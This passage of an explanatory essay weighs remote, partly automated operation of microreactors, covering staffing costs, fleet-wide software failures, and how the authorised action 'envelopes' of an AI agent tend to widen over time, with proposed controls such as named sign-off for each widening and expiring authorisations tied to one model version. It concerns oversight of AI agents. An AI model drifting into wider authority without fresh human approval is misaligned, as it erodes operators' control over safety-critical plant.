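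For remote sites, the argument is partly about the cost of staffing. Keeping one post filled around the clock takes 168 hours of work a week, or about five employees, allowing for leave and training. A plant with two operators on every shift would need about ten, which is a heavy cost for a reactor that serves a few hundred people. The alternative may be a diesel generator, whose fumes and fuel deliveries also carry risks. ExecutiveGov reports that in August 2026 the US Army awarded up to $2.2 billion to five companies to build and operate microreactors at military installations.

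### The case against

A distant operator would have the least practice at the hardest part of the job. If each of 30 reactors needs attention about once a month, their operator will deal with roughly one problem a day, most of them minor. But a severe storm or a faulty software update could affect many of the reactors in the same hour. Copies of the same software have the same faults, so a fleet can fail together even if its reactors are hundreds of miles apart. Updating a few reactors first, and waiting before updating the rest, would limit this danger.

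Envelopes also tend to grow. A year of harmless 15-minute address blocks is almost no evidence that an agent can safely disconnect a pump, but after such a year the agent will seem ready for 30-minute blocks, then for more of them, then for disconnecting machines. Ghanem requires a named person to record a decision for every widening, which at least makes the sequence visible.

A company could also give every authorisation an expiry date and tie it to one version of the model, one set of sensors and one list of actions. If any of these changed, or if nobody renewed the authorisation in time, the function would need approval to act again. People would therefore have to produce new evidence to let the function keep acting without approval.
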